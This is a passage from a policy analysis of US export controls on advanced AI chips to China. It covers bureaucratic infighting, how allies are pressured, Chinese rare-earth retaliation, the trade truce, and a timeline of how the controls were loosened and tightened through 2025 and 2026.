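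A law would normally be more durable than a licence, but Congress has been much more interested in preventing sales than in guaranteeing them. Introl reports that the House passed a separate bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, and the annual defence bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. Congress could therefore set a lasting minimum for how strict the controls are, but it is unlikely to set a maximum. An international agreement might not help much either, because World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict trade for security reasons, and the United States insists on judging for itself when those reasons apply.

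China's ability to retaliate may make American promises of restraint more believable. If Washington would lose its supply of important minerals by breaking a promise, Chinese companies have some reason to expect it to keep that promise. But they would still have to trust that Washington won't find other suppliers first.

Even a believable promise might not change Beijing's plans. In *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the more influential people in Beijing want to build up China's chip industry and stop using Nvidia's chips altogether. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200s that Washington had approved fits this view.

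### What do American companies and officials want?

Partial control could also last because the people who can change it keep blocking each other. Chip companies push for looser rules. China accounts for only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue but could become a much larger market, and Nvidia lobbied hard for the H200 sales. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Jensen Huang largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China weaker chips is good for national security. *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (The Business Times, 2026) predicted that American technology executives would press for more leniency at Trump's November summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

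Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pushed for tighter controls, even though the government collects 25% of H200 sales. That income is tiny by federal standards. The Commerce Department, which administers the controls, resisted. Caputo and Curi's sources said Trump had approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but Commerce had not carried it out. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the action "will start a trade war with China".

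These accounts come from unnamed officials, some of whom clearly dislike Lutnick. Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) also reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick, which Commerce denies. But the delay is easy to check. *Scoop* found that Commerce had added no company to its Entity List for more than a year. State, Defense and Energy also sit on the committee that decides on additions, but Commerce leads it. A department that opposes a new restriction can therefore delay it without persuading the others.

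A scandal then weakened the resistance. In November, Huang lost his job after revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of being a Chinese agent. The Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections. Within days, the government released its rule on foreign data centres, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that Commerce seemed to have been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

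Trump softened the message within hours. He said he understood "both sides" and that taking action could cause "a blow-up with China". Later that week, Bessent said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The case-by-case policy on H200s was still in force, so Bessent, who had fought for tighter controls, publicly accepted rules that stopped well short of total denial.

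### How much will allies accept?

Washington can pressure a foreign company or its government. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) use ASML as an example: the United States could threaten the company directly or press the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports.

Threatening companies one at a time works well when they depend on each other's choices. If several firms use a Chinese technology and one abandons it, the technology becomes less useful to the rest, so the next firm gives in more easily. This matters less for a single company such as ASML. Pressing the government instead lets Washington combine threats against several companies. Suppose ASML's Chinese sales are worth 8 to it, and losing American parts would cost it 5. ASML would refuse to stop selling. If Washington could also threaten other Dutch companies with losses of 6, the Dutch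 government would face a total loss of 11, more than the sales are worth, and would have a reason to stop them.

The same arithmetic limits what Washington can demand. If the Netherlands would lose 15 from a wider ban, perhaps because China would retaliate, threats worth 11 wouldn't be enough, and the two governments might agree on a narrower ban. Washington could offer money or other favours to make up the difference. Park argues that such controls fail without almost complete cooperation, so Washington has to keep compensating the countries that would gain most by not complying. It has sometimes backed down. Morrison Foerster writes that the Trump administration dropped the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from partners, allies and industry, and negotiators have softened the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more chipmaking machines.

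Park, by contrast, concludes that a government that wants its controls to work has to restrict more companies and countries than it first intended, because a complex supply chain offers many ways around a restriction. That could produce ever wider controls instead of a stable partial regime. The November rule, which requires licences for five more countries, is an example. But Washington left most countries out of that requirement and exempted American-owned buyers, which suggests that the downsides of widening the controls still limit how far it will go.

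### Rare earths and summit bargaining

China can make tighter controls expensive for the United States. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Manufacturers use these minerals in chips and military equipment. China makes 99% of the world's newly produced low-purity gallium. Losing a supplier with that share would make a buyer's costs ten times as high if *ε* is again 3, though the real effect would depend on stockpiles, recycling and purchases through other countries. In 2025, Beijing's controls on rare earths helped push Washington to back down in the trade war.

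The threat of retaliation can keep controls partial even when total denial would otherwise be better policy. In year 2 of the model, tightening the controls from 0.71 to 1 reduces China's computing power by 6 units. If retaliation would hurt Washington as much as an extra 10 units of Chinese computing power, tightening is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 60%.

Since November 2025, the United States and China have suspended some of their own restrictions under a truce. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half-owned by firms on the Entity List, for a year (Federal Register, 2025). China suspended its wider rare-earth controls and its ban on the three minerals. On 9 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension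 to 10 January 2027. China announced the same day that it would extend its suspension of the rare-earth controls by two months, to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

The truce survived the November chip rule. Beijing said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its mineral ban run out, but Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move goes further.

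Both leaders have reasons to avoid a larger fight. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Trump wants deals such as a Chinese airline's order for 50 Boeing jets. Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said officials in Beijing blame the November rule on divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Trump also lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive, which it did later in November. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for China.

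But the bargaining hasn't produced agreement on a level of control both sides could accept. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new deal on tariffs, rare earths or technology. Two-month extensions give each side a reason to wait for the next meeting, but they are far too short for a company deciding whether to build a chip factory.

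China's leverage could also shrink. The theory of coercion applies to Beijing as much as to Washington. If China keeps threatening to withhold minerals, the United States has more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Because the leverage depends on a nearly complete monopoly, even a modest alternative supply would weaken it. American officials could then tighten the chip controls at less risk.

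### Has policy settled at all?

An obvious objection is that a policy that changes every few months hasn't settled anywhere. Since early 2025, Washington has loosened the chip controls about as often as it has tightened them:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, in effect banning it | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
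| July and August 2025 | Reopened H20 sales | Looser |
| September 2025 | Issued the Affiliates Rule | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opened H200 sales to case-by-case review | Looser |
| May 2026 | Restated the licence rule for Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricted rentals and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

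Some of these changes were less clear than the labels suggest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes how the agency abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect. At the same time, the agency warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. The May 2026 guidance repeated a requirement from 2023 that had never lapsed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The guidance counts as tighter mainly because some companies apparently believed the requirement had lapsed.

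But the swings have stayed within limits. Washington has never gone back to unrestricted sales, licensed Blackwell chips for China or given up its controls on chipmaking machines. It also hasn't come close to stopping every chip. Nvidia's lobbying, the trade truce and allied complaints helped loosen the controls when they were tight, while smuggling cases, scandals and pressure from Congress helped tighten them after looser periods. These forces could keep the regime partly porous for years without anyone having chosen how porous it should be.

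Such a regime would lack the main advantage of deliberate partial control. If Chinese companies can't predict American policy, they will probably prepare for total denial. Suppose they do, and Washington is equally likely to be at 0.71 or at total denial in year 5. China's expected computing power is then 97, the average of 104 at 0.71 and 90 at total denial. That is more than the 90 under steady total denial, and much more than the 84 under a partial limit that Chinese companies trusted.

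The range could also move. The November rule may make the regime much less porous if officials enforce it strictly. The Institute for Progress had forecast that foreign rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. A war scare over Taiwan, or clear evidence that AI was about to give one side a decisive military advantage, could persuade Washington to tighten controls and accept Chinese retaliation. A broad trade deal could instead allow sales of better chips. The defence bill would make such a deal harder, because Trump could no longer offer Xi Blackwell chips on his own authority.
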